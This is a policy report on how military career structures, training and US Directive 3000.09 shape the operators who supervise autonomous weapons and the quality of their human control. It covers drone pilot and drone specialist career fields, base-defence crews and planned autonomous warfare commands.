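# Career structures for operators who supervise autonomous weapons, and the quality of human control

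## What human control requires of an operator

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The operator is the person who activates, watches, directs or can stop the weapon. Navies have used such weapons since the late 1970s, when the American Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, came into service. Some newer designs travel much further from the people who launch them. Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and most delegations have stressed the importance of human control.

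Operators exercise that control as part of a military job. The military selects them, decides how much training is enough, sets the length of their shifts and postings, and writes the reports on which their promotion depends. These arrangements make up a career structure. The Pentagon may soon have to design one on a large scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Such a command would have to find people and give them posts to be promoted into.

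The definition above is close to the US Department of Defense's, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch have adopted in substance. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) objects that no existing or foreseeable weapon meets that test, so the British definition obscures the problems of weapons already in service. The paper also objects that the American definition is too broad and arguably includes landmines. There is still no agreement on the term as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The broad definition is more useful for a study of operators because it includes air-defence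 systems that have had crews for decades.

### Steering, approving and supervising

Operators of modern weapons choose targets, approve a program's choices, or watch a program that attacks on its own. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) places these roles on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level 1 a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level 2 a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3 the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At level 4 the program selects and attacks while a person watches and can call off the attack. At level 5 no person is involved once the weapon is active.

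Steering is at the top of this scale. The operator of a wire-guided missile flies it to the target by hand, and the pilot and sensor operator of an MQ-9 Reaper drone control each use of its weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that drones of this type have relatively little automation.

An operator who approves attacks waits for the machine to propose one. Many loitering munitions, small expendable aircraft that circle an area in search of a target, can work this way, with the software identifying and tracking the target and the operator authorising the strike. Bode (2025) finds in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that most loitering munitions also seem to have a latent ability to attack without approval, so whether an operator approves or merely watches may depend on settings and orders. STM, the maker of the Kargu-2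 loitering munition, maintains that an operator fully performs its missions. But Bode recounts that STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode, and that a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the weapon without human supervision. STM disputed the panel's account.

The crews of Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS supervise systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells. In supervisory control, as specialists call it, the machine does the task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences of this type by 2015. If the operator falls asleep, a supervised system can keep firing, whereas a system that needs approval for each attack will not fire.

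The Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition, is under less human control than a supervised weapon. It can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack them with no one intervening after activation, so any human control comes before launch.

US policy gives some weight to human supervision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts several classes, including weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and can intervene, and that they engage objects, not people.

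### What makes control meaningful

Meaningful human control requires a person's part in the use of force to be informed and effective, not a formality. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 and wanted it to apply to every individual attack. Scholars now broadly agree that "mere" human control is not enough (Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*), but the concept of meaningful human control remains vague and contested in law.

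Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 tried to give it content in a paper for the Geneva delegates of 2016. A person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not in their view exercise control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, name four elements that control needs instead:

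- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting;
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Information and the chance to intervene depend on the user as much as on the machine, because the user must be able to interpret the information and recognise when to intervene. Roff and Moyes therefore count training among the measures needed to secure control before a war begins. They also place the duty of control low in the hierarchy. On their account, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order, and a general's approval of the wider operation does not count as control over the attacks within it.

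The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed in 2014 that a commander should have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has had such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that for most of history no one could call back a projectile. They give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, with seconds to decide and a display that shows only what sensors and computers supply. They still regard the pilot as in control, unlike a person who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on, because the pilot knows what the missile does, where it fails and what the wider situation is, and can judge whether the shot is lawful. This reply is persuasive, but because it requires less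 direct information, it relies more on the operator's own knowledge and judgment. Proper training is part of the third of their three components of meaningful control, alongside the design and testing of the weapon.

The most developed theory of meaningful human control is in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an act when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats the weapon, its interface and its operators together as such a mechanism, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

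One proposed condition for human control is tracking, which requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which they depend. For example, the system must register children if they are at the target, not register any if there are none, and change its behaviour accordingly. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies faultlessly failed this test because it was actually detecting snow in the background, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The reasons need not be the operator's own, and may be those of a designer or a legislator. But the operator is part of the system, and one who approves whatever appears on the screen adds nothing to its ability to respond to those reasons.

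The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. By the same logic, before relying on an automatic collision-avoidance system, a pilot should check whether it will let them do what their duty requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this obligation to users and operators generally.

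Operators' careers matter to their account of how tracing fails. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have had too little training or experience with it. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Here no one does both, so a responsibility gap opens even though nobody meant any harm. The commanders' inexperience makes a mistake more likely and also leaves no one who could properly answer for it. They write that tracing requires that there always be individuals "capable and motivated" to prevent unwanted outcomes, and they suggest new systems of training and licensing for users.

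Tracing leaves a loophole because one person anywhere in the chain can satisfy it. A well-informed commander might do so while a poorly prepared operator sits at the console. Some writers hold that control lies mainly with designers and commanders. Such a commander can answer for the decision to use the weapon, but cannot notice from elsewhere that the track on the operator's screen has begun to look like an airliner.

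Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the person supervising a weapon must act as a fail-safe when it malfunctions, be someone a court can hold responsible for a crime, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions over life and property. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default, allow levels 3 and 4 only as exceptions that states have agreed on, and generally rule out level 5. At every permitted level, the quality of the person's involvement depends on design and training. Designers must supply information and reasons that a person can follow. Trainers must teach how the weapon fails and how hard its behaviour is to predict. They must also guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or trust its silence, when other evidence shows it is wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this bias grows worse when the operator can only veto what the machine has already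 decided. They do not consider training a "panacea", because it does not settle which decisions a person must keep.

### Appropriate levels of judgment

The US Department of Defense requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The United States does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", and its government has argued in Geneva that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. This is reasonable, since a missile defence crew and a drone crew work very differently. But "appropriate" has no agreed measure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the ambiguity of its 2012 policy in the new one.

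The American sentence requires the weapon's designers to make judgment possible, and for operators this matters more than the sentence's adjective. Whether operators exercise any judgment depends on other provisions, including training rules and a general duty of care on those who use the weapon. The department also asks for interfaces that are clear to "trained operators". Much like the advocates of meaningful control, it assumes that operators will be trained.

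In a study of air defences, loitering munitions and decision-support software, based on public sources, Bode argues that over decades of practice states have come to accept a reduced form of control as adequate, without ever deciding to do so. Air-defence operators have changed from active controllers into passive supervisors, a role that gives them less to do but is harder. They have too little to do for long periods, then a couple of seconds to decide when the system prompts them. Bode's evidence covers how states design and use these systems. It does not measure what individual operators decide or show whether better-prepared crews would have done better.

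### From career to decision

All these writers assume that the operator understands the weapon, is paying attention and is willing to stop it. Apart from discussing training and licensing, they say little about what produces such an operator. The claim to test is therefore that career structure shapes operators' skill, numbers, alertness, motives and standing, which in turn shape their decisions when a machine is about to use force.

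Skill depends on whom the service selects, how it qualifies them and how long it keeps them in the post. The number of operators depends on how many people enter the field and stay, and it determines how many machines each operator must watch. Alertness depends on shifts, rest and the effects of months or years of the work. Motives depend partly on what superiors reward, such as the number of strikes or the decision to stop an attack. Standing, the least tangible of the five, is the rank and reputation that decide whether a sergeant who distrusts the machine gets a hearing from a colonel who trusts it.

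Differences in career structure can fail to affect the quality of human control in two ways. Two services may run quite different careers and end up with much the same operators. Or the operators may differ, in fatigue for instance, without any effect on their decisions, because the weapon leaves too little time or the display hides the error. Most of the research concerns how careers affect operators, and it measures staffing, tiredness or symptoms rather than what operators did with the weapon. A finding that overworked crews are more distressed is good evidence about the crews, but it is evidence about control only if the distress is also shown to affect how they supervise the weapon.

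### Three measures of control quality

This report defines control quality by what an operator does in practice, using three measures that an observer can check: the share of wrong machine recommendations the operator rejects, the share of right ones the operator accepts, and the time the operator takes to intervene. Under supervisory control, letting the machine proceed counts as acceptance.

The share of wrong recommendations an operator rejects and the share of right ones they accept have to stay separate, because a combined score can hide a lack of control. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. An operator who approves all of them makes the correct choice 980 times, or 98 per cent, but exercises no control. A more critical colleague rejects 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 49 of the 980 right ones, which gives 946 correct choices, or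 94.6 per cent. The colleague's overall score is lower, but they rejected 75 per cent of the wrong recommendations and accepted 95 per cent of the right ones, while the first operator rejected none and accepted all. When the two shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, the operator approves right and wrong recommendations equally often and so does no better than chance at telling them apart.

In war, a wrong approval may kill civilians or friendly troops, and a wrong refusal may kill the crew of a ship under missile attack. A policy of rejecting everything doubtful would therefore not solve the problem.

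Time to intervene is the time between the first sign available to the operator that something is wrong and the command that stops the weapon. It means little unless compared with the time the weapon allows. Ten seconds is quick for a drone crew that has been watching a house all morning, but too slow for an air-defence crew that has only two. For a supervisor, rejecting an attack too late has the same effect as accepting it. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 raised a similar concern beyond missile defence, warning that AI targeting may outpace the people meant to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

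These measures can be calculated only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. In combat, finding out may take months of investigation, and the errors may never be discovered, so the measures are easier to collect in laboratories and simulators. The measures also cover only performance. An operator could score well on all three and still not realize that they would be accountable for the weapon's failures, in which case someone else would have to meet the tracing condition.

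## How armed forces organise the job

An operator's career starts with the service's decision about who will supervise the weapon. The service can borrow people from another trade, create a new trade, rely on a few senior experts, add the work to troops' existing duties, or build a separate command around it. The US armed forces have tried or announced each of these since 2008, and in 2024 Ukraine made unmanned systems a branch of its armed forces. The services publish little about this beyond numbers of people, posts and course weeks, so any link between these arrangements and the quality of human control is an inference.

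### Borrowed pilots

In under a decade from 2008, the US Air Force more than quadrupled the number of drone pilots it needed, but it could not fill all the posts. It covered part of the shortfall by temporarily assigning pilots of crewed aircraft. In March 2016 they made up 37 per cent of the people in drone pilot posts, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Air Force headquarters staff told the auditors that no other career field relied as heavily on temporary staff.

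Borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft is quick because they can already fly, work in shared airspace and follow rules of engagement. But they go back to their own aircraft, and the auditors warned that the Air Force risked losing the pilots' drone experience.

With a weapon that selects its own targets, that loss would be more serious. A pilot who steers the aircraft practises the central skill on every flight, but a supervisor's central skill is noticing rare mistakes, and a short posting may not include any. Suppose a system misidentifies a target once in every 500 alerts on average. An operator who handles 100 alerts in a posting has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake, while one who stays five times as long has about a 63 per cent chance. Simulators can make up some of the difference, but only with mistakes that somebody has already met or imagined.

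The Air Force and the Army also paid private contractors to fly some drones, and as of 2017 neither had evaluated its mix of troops, civilians and contractors. By 2024 the Air Force no longer temporarily assigned pilots of crewed aircraft to drones, and it had more than enough permanent drone pilots to fill its posts.

### A career field for drone pilots

While borrowing pilots, the Air Force also began to train its own. Nuzzi recounts in *18X hits major milestone* that the service first planned to send 100 graduates of ordinary pilot training to drones each year. In 2009 it created a separate career field, coded 18X, for pilots of remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force's term for large drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper.

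The first entrants to the U.S. Air Force's training pipeline for remotely piloted aircraft pilots joined five trial classes of about ten people each and already had experience in different fields, according to Rio Rosado's *Pipeline MQ-9 Pilots step into leadership*. Once the Air Force had a formal course, it chose entrants through the boards that select new personnel or candidates for flying training. Graduates received the same incentive pay as other aviators and owed six years' service, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials announce remotely piloted aircraft pilot training pipeline*.

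An 18X pilot can now spend a whole career on drones. The Air Force's highest pilot rating, command pilot, requires 15 years as a rated pilot and 3,000 flying hours. Until 2025 the only drone pilots who held it had flown other aircraft first. 18X officers have also begun to command squadrons. The commander of the 17th Attack Squadron told Nuzzi he was the first from the field to lead it. The field therefore took about 15 years to produce its own senior officers. On the same timetable, a field founded in 2026 would have commanders from its own ranks around 2041. Until then, an operator who distrusted the machine would have to convince a superior who had trained for a different job and never supervised one.

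Expertise in such a field may be specific to one aircraft, which is a weakness. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that the Air Force wants 500 new drones to succeed the MQ-9 Reaper. If 18X pilots move to the successor, their experience of judging a target through a distant sensor should carry over, but their knowledge of how the Reaper in particular fails will not.

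The Air Force has mostly reserved pilot jobs for officers. In 2018 it told Congress that it planned to have enlisted pilots fly the RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone.

The Royal Air Force, like the US Air Force before it created the 18X field, at first crewed its Reapers with pilots from other aircraft. In 2013 it awarded wings to its first pilots trained only for drones. The two air forces flew the same aircraft and began training dedicated drone pilots within a few years of each other, which suggests that demand for crews drove the change more than any national theory of control.

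### The Army's drone specialists

The US Army gives most of this work to enlisted soldiers and has changed how it defines the job several times. Until 2020 it had one military occupational specialty, or career field, for drone operators, with extra codes to show whether they flew the Shadow or the larger Gray Eagle. It then told GAO that it would split the two groups. Now it is merging operators of tactical drones with the soldiers who repair them into one specialty, 15X. According to Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026), this is because the Shadow, now retired, needed separate specialists, whereas one soldier can both fly and maintain most of the small drones that replaced it.

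New recruits and experienced soldiers who are retraining take the 15X course together. The 15-week course at Fort Huachuca in Arizona covers assembling, repairing and flying drones of all sizes, by day and night and against an opposing force. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that 250 soldiers had graduated by the end of August 2026 and that the Army expected 770 by the end of the year. Graduates may join infantry units or form drone teams that work behind the front line, as artillery crews do.

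Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the course, told Nieberg that recruits once had one rifle to learn, but he must now make sure a student can shoot "30 weapons". Instructors aim for a "jack of all trades" and adjust the material for every class. If the figure of 30 is literal, the course allows half a week for each weapon. This training produces soldiers who can learn to use an unfamiliar drone quickly, which is useful because the Army keeps buying new ones. It probably does not teach them the conditions in which a particular target-recognition program fails. They would have to learn those later, in their units, and could do so only if they stayed with the same system long enough.

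The field is too young to show how long people stay or what they do next, but it may have posts for them. On 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the Army ordered the creation of 15X positions in "all applicable Army units" (Slayton, 2026, *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*).

### Experts who advise commanders

The same order covers a much smaller and more senior group, the 390A robotics technicians. They are warrant officers, who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers and serve mainly as technical experts. *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the first ten, who graduated on 2 October 2026. Selection included interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of coding, software and robotics. In the 19-week course, students wrote code and worked with ground robots,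 drones, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. One graduate had nearly two decades of experience with drones and is now teaching the next class.

These technicians advise commanders at brigade and group level, where Chief Warrant Officer Michael Updike, who designed the programme, had noticed that people did not understand how to fit robots into operations. They do not join the twelve-man teams at the core of Special Forces. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) quotes a release in which Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown explained that the work could not be "an additional task or an additional hat" for a team member who already has a demanding speciality.

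Army special operations distinguishes the operator, who is good at piloting, deploying and maintaining drones, from the integrator, who understands the networks and software well enough to take a system apart and rebuild it (Wasickanin, *Forging Overmatch*, 2026). The two take different courses, and integrators study machine learning and sensor processing.

One reason for the choice of rank was to keep soldiers who had spent years on robots. Before the job existed, they risked being passed over for promotion because they had missed the usual posts, according to *Army Special Operations To Create New Robotics Specialty*, a report on the trade site Soldier Systems Daily. Another reason it gives is that Congress has let the services directly commission people with technical experience, so the Army could recruit from industry and universities. A specialist hired this way would bring knowledge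 that no military course supplies, but little combat experience.

The 390A job partly closes the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because a technician at the commander's side can explain a weapon's limits before the commander decides to use it. But there are only ten graduates, and the job is at brigade headquarters, so the soldier at the console still has to recognise an error when it appears.

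### Base defence stops being a side duty

Many troops who operate weapons do so on top of another job. In September 2026 the US Air Force decided that this was no longer good enough for protecting its bases from drones and missiles. General Ken Wilsbach, the chief of staff, said a new point-defence career field would be operational within two years and the mission would no longer be a "side hustle" (Campbell, 2026, *Air Force to create new career field to defend bases from drones*). Iranian drones had repeatedly attacked American bases during the war that began earlier that year.

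The Air Force has already tested units of about 20 enlisted airmen from aviation and battle-management jobs, who trained for about three weeks at a joint school in Oklahoma. It has not said whether the permanent career field will include officers, whether serving airmen can transfer into it, or which weapons its members will operate. One security squadron planned to qualify about 210 airmen on shotguns and on a computerised sight that tracks moving drones, so the work ranges from ordinary shooting to supervising software.

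This may be the most important of the new fields for human control. If the Air Force gives its point-defence airmen autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's exemption of base defences from senior review will rest partly on their supervision. Sentries with three weeks of training and another job to return to would be weak support for that exemption. A permanent field should provide better supervision, because the same people would work with the system through many alerts, including false ones.

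The Army is broadening the job of its missile-defence crews at the same time. From October 2026 it is combining the soldiers who operate the fire control of Patriot, a missile-defence system that can engage automatically, with those who operate its launchers, in a new specialty called 14W. A staff commentary in Small Wars Journal, which has no data on performance, warned that each soldier would carry "double the cognitive workload", since fire control is mainly computer work and launching is mainly mechanical. Crews on constant operations in the Middle East may also lack the time for cross-training. The commentary allows that the merger could improve crews in the long run, and a soldier who understands the launcher might be more useful in a small crew. But learning hydraulics leaves soldiers less time at the screen where a false track would appear.

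### Separate branches and commands

President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces in February 2024, as a branch alongside the army, navy and air force. Robert Brovdi, who took command in June 2025, had made his name leading a drone unit in the war. Drone operators in this branch can therefore serve under commanders who came up through the same work, which became possible in the American 18X field only after about 15 years. This happens faster in war because units form, grow and promote their own people within months. Ukraine's ground brigades also keep their own drone units, whose operators fight alongside those of the new branch.

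In the United States, Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and will need legislation from Congress. US Special Operations Command already has similar powers, including its own equipment budget, but the army, navy and air force still recruit its people and run their promotions. The services seem likely to manage careers in the new command too, since Hegseth said that each military department would phase in its own framework of specialties for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters".

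Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component of the new command. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that the Army also ordered its vice chief of staff, in a memo of 1 October 2026, to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

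A command of this kind can collect accounts of how a weapon went wrong in one theatre and pass them to crews in another, and it gives experienced operators somewhere to go after their first posting. It can also draw the best of them away from the consoles. Hegseth presented the command mainly as a way to buy and adapt equipment faster by linking operators with entrepreneurs. Experienced supervisors will be in demand for that work too, and those who move into procurement will leave less experienced colleagues at the consoles.

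### Who will supervise the Air Force's drone wingmen

The Air Force has not chosen among these arrangements for its collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), armed drones that fly partly on their own alongside crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs into production, expects them in service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

Fighter pilots will direct the US Air Force's drone wingmen in the air. F-22 pilots are due to be first, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the planned F-47, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. Stassis (2026) reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that an F-22 pilot gave one of the drones high-level directives during a flight and left the flying to its software. The drones will also have their own squadrons. Wilsbach told Congress that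 these could include Air National Guard and Air Force Reserve units, as Losey (2025) reported in *US Air Force drone wingmen to get own squadrons, chief nominee says*.

The Air Force has not decided who will serve in those squadrons. In 2024 Lieutenant General David Harris, the head of the office that plans the Air Force's future, thought the work might call for people who were part pilot, part intelligence officer and part mechanic (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Will Unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft Mean Airmen Need New AFSCs?*, 2024; an AFSC is the Air Force's code for a specialty). In 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, an MQ-9 pilot who commands the unit that tests how to use the drones, told a panel that the Air Force was still working out whether existing specialties would do (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, transcript, 2026).

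A series of flights in April 2026 gives some idea of the ground job. Members of Jensen's own unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, used a rugged laptop to load mission plans, start the take-off and send the drone new orders in flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* also reports the manufacturer's claim that a handful of maintainers needed only a few days of training.

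Fighter pilots supervise the drones while flying their own aircraft and trying to survive a fight, so supervision is in effect a side duty. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, one of the Air Force's senior acquisition officers, warned in December 2026 that the service risked "drowning people in the data". There is still a good argument for using these pilots. They are close to the fight, they understand air combat and they can judge whether a target makes sense in a way that someone with a laptop at a distant base may not. The drawback is that nobody on the mission has supervising the drones as their main job.

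Jensen expects several people, potentially dozens, to handle a drone in turn during its flight, so meaningful control would depend on the handovers. A pilot who takes over in mid-mission has to know what the previous controller ordered and which targets the drone may attack, and someone has to be answerable for the whole mission. This would be easier if operators shared a career in which they trained together on the same procedures than if they were a loose mix of fighter pilots and ground staff from several specialties.

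Pilots' trust in these drones has so far grown with experience. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, told the same panel that pilots in a simulator at first wanted to control every detail but later asked for less information, because they had watched the drone perform correctly hundreds of times. Asking for less information is sensible if the software is reliable and pilots still notice when it makes an error. Helfrich gave no figures for how often they did.

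### Specialists, or a skill for every soldier

Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, makes the Army's fullest case for specialists in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He served as a battalion operations officer with the 82nd Airborne Division in the Middle East, where a single computer at a launch site could take in up to 20 sensor feeds at once. Across a brigade, that could mean hundreds of feeds and even more machine detections. He argues that the soldier's work moves from flying to checking detections, spotting false alarms, settling conflicting information and recognising when an algorithm has begun to perform badly. He thinks that soldiers who do this as an extra duty cannot become good enough at it, even with short courses.

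Ziller wants a new specialty inside the infantry and armoured branches, modelled on mortar crews, who are experts in their weapon and still belong to the unit they support. The 15X field meets this proposal only in part, since the aviation branch trains its soldiers and the course emphasises large drones. He also wants operators to be selected by aptitude and observed performance, with less reliance on volunteers, and to treat the machine's recommendations with "disciplined skepticism". This comes closer than any of the official announcements to describing an operator who would reject wrong recommendations. However, the proposal rests on one officer's experience, and Ziller does not compare specialists with part-timers.

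One argument for teaching drone skills widely is that most platoons will meet drones without a 15X soldier, even if the Army reaches its target of 770 new ones in 2026. The Army already teaches basic drone skills to every recruit. It has also run a three-week pilot course for senior sergeants and for officers from first lieutenant to major (U.S. Army, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, 2026). Ziller himself argues that commanders must know when to override an automated recommendation, which a specialist cannot do for them. As a cheaper alternative to a career field, the Pentagon's innovation unit is recruiting about 100 drone pilots for a competition and building a standing registry of operators across the services (Terrill, *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*, 2026). A registry makes skilled people easier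 to find without moving them out of their jobs.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether automation makes the operator's job easier. Jensen wants the control tablet to need no more of a manual than a smartphone does, and if he is right, almost any trained soldier could use it. Ziller expects the flying to become easier and the judgement harder. Both could be right, because a simple interface lowers the skill needed only while the software works correctly. When it fails, the operator has to notice something the interface does not show, which requires knowing how the system tends to behave. The argument for specialists is therefore strongest for operators who can stop a weapon that selects its own targets, and much weaker for soldiers who fly small scouting drones by hand. Wider training is still useful, because a company commander who knows something about the software is more likely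 to listen when a specialist wants to hold fire.

This argument is plausible, but neither GAO's audit nor the announcements of the new career fields compare how different career designs affect operators' decisions. The services have chosen among these designs to fill posts, relieve overloaded soldiers or keep scarce experts.

The Army has not checked whether its entrance examination, a general aptitude test for recruits, predicts how well drone operators do in training and on the job. This is a simpler question than which career makes them good supervisors. GAO recommended the check in 2017, and the Army replied that 98 per cent of students graduated. GAO did not accept this as evidence, because Army officials had said that senior leaders pressed the school to get students through. The Army took no action, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

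The Patriot merger will for a while leave the Army with both soldiers who trained only on fire control and soldiers who trained on everything. The Army could compare them by running both groups through the same simulated attacks, with some false tracks among the real ones, and counting how many false tracks each group refuses to fire on and how many real missiles each lets through.

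## What doctrine requires before someone may supervise a weapon

To run that comparison, the Army would first have to decide what score makes a crew good enough. Military rules seldom set one for people who supervise weapons. Most impose a general duty to train, which a service can meet by running a course. An outsider could check whether a particular operator had met a testable standard, such as a required number of practice hours, a pass mark, or a rule that operators requalify when the weapon's software changes.

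A pass mark can be simple. Suppose an operator faces 20 simulated alerts, ten genuine and ten false, and passes by judging at least eight of each correctly. An operator who judges each kind correctly nine times in ten will pass about 86 per cent of the time. One who guesses will pass about three times in a thousand, and one who approves every alert will always fail. The test's weakness is that false alerts are far more common in it than in service. It measures whether operators can tell genuine alerts from false ones when they are looking for errors, which is easier than noticing a single error after months without any.

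### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the heads of the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to establish training, doctrine and procedures for each autonomous weapon and each semi-autonomous one, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. They must "certify" that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it with appropriate judgment and within the law of war. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including under enemy countermeasures.

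The certificate confirms that the operator was trained, but not that they can do the job. The directive sets no minimum training hours, pass mark or expiry date for the certificate. The duty to certify also covers only operators. The duty for commanders is looser, requiring only that they understand the weapon, although commanders are the ones who overestimate it in the responsibility gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

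The directive's rules on interfaces are more specific. The display must show which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take, and it must give clear feedback on the system's status. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An engineer can check each of these requirements, but the result depends on the operator. An interface that experienced testers easily understand may confuse a sentry fresh from a three-week course, and the directive does not specify how much training a "trained operator" must have.

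The closest thing to an examination comes just before a weapon enters service. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that a demonstration has shown that the interface, doctrine and training together allow people to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. A weapon whose crews could not tell false targets from real ones ought to fail this review, although the officials decide for themselves what counts as a sufficient demonstration. The review covers only the crews at that time. Unless a major change to the weapon brings a new review, a crew that takes over five years later has a certificate but has not been through a review.

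Training also enters the process late. The earlier review, before formal development, covers the design, the test plans and the legal position, but not training. A service may therefore discover that a weapon needs highly experienced supervisors only when the weapon is nearly ready. The US Air Force needed about 15 years to bring its first dedicated drone pilots to squadron command.

Many of the weapons that people supervise skip both reviews, because the directive exempts supervised defences against sudden or massed attack. Patriot, whose crew training drew criticism after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, is one such weapon. The services must still certify the operators of exempt systems, but the three officials do not have to verify the training. The exemption therefore removes the main outside check on the supervision that is meant to justify it. For weapons that do need review,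 the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, but the duty to certify operators remains.

The biggest gap is that the directive does not oblige certified operators to qualify again after a software update, although it allows for weapons whose behaviour changes, sometimes at short notice. After a software change, the service must retest critical safety features and identify any new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can enter. Before fielding, the three officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If a change to the algorithms takes a weapon substantially outside its earlier approval, the officials must review it again before fielding, and that review covers training. For smaller updates and updates to exempt weapons, the only review of training is the service's periodic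 one. If a smaller update changes the conditions in which a weapon mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, the operator's certificate remains valid, but what the operator learned from the old version may now be misleading.

The directive requires "workforce certification processes, talent management, and curricula" for the staff who test these weapons, which comes close to describing a career structure. It has no equivalent requirement for operators. The under secretary for personnel and readiness sets policy on their training, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs develops joint training, and the services certify them, but none of these offices has to set a pass mark.

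A general standard can reasonably be defended, because one directive covers ships' guns, missile batteries and loitering munitions, and a number of hours that suits one of them would be wrong for the others. The services can set figures in their own manuals, as the Army has for some of its drone units. But a service that sets its own standard also has posts to fill, which may give it a reason to make the standard less strict.

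### The order to revise it

The text described above dates from January 2023. It was the first major update since the 2012 original, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again. The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive and makes commanders at every level personally accountable for obligations under it, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

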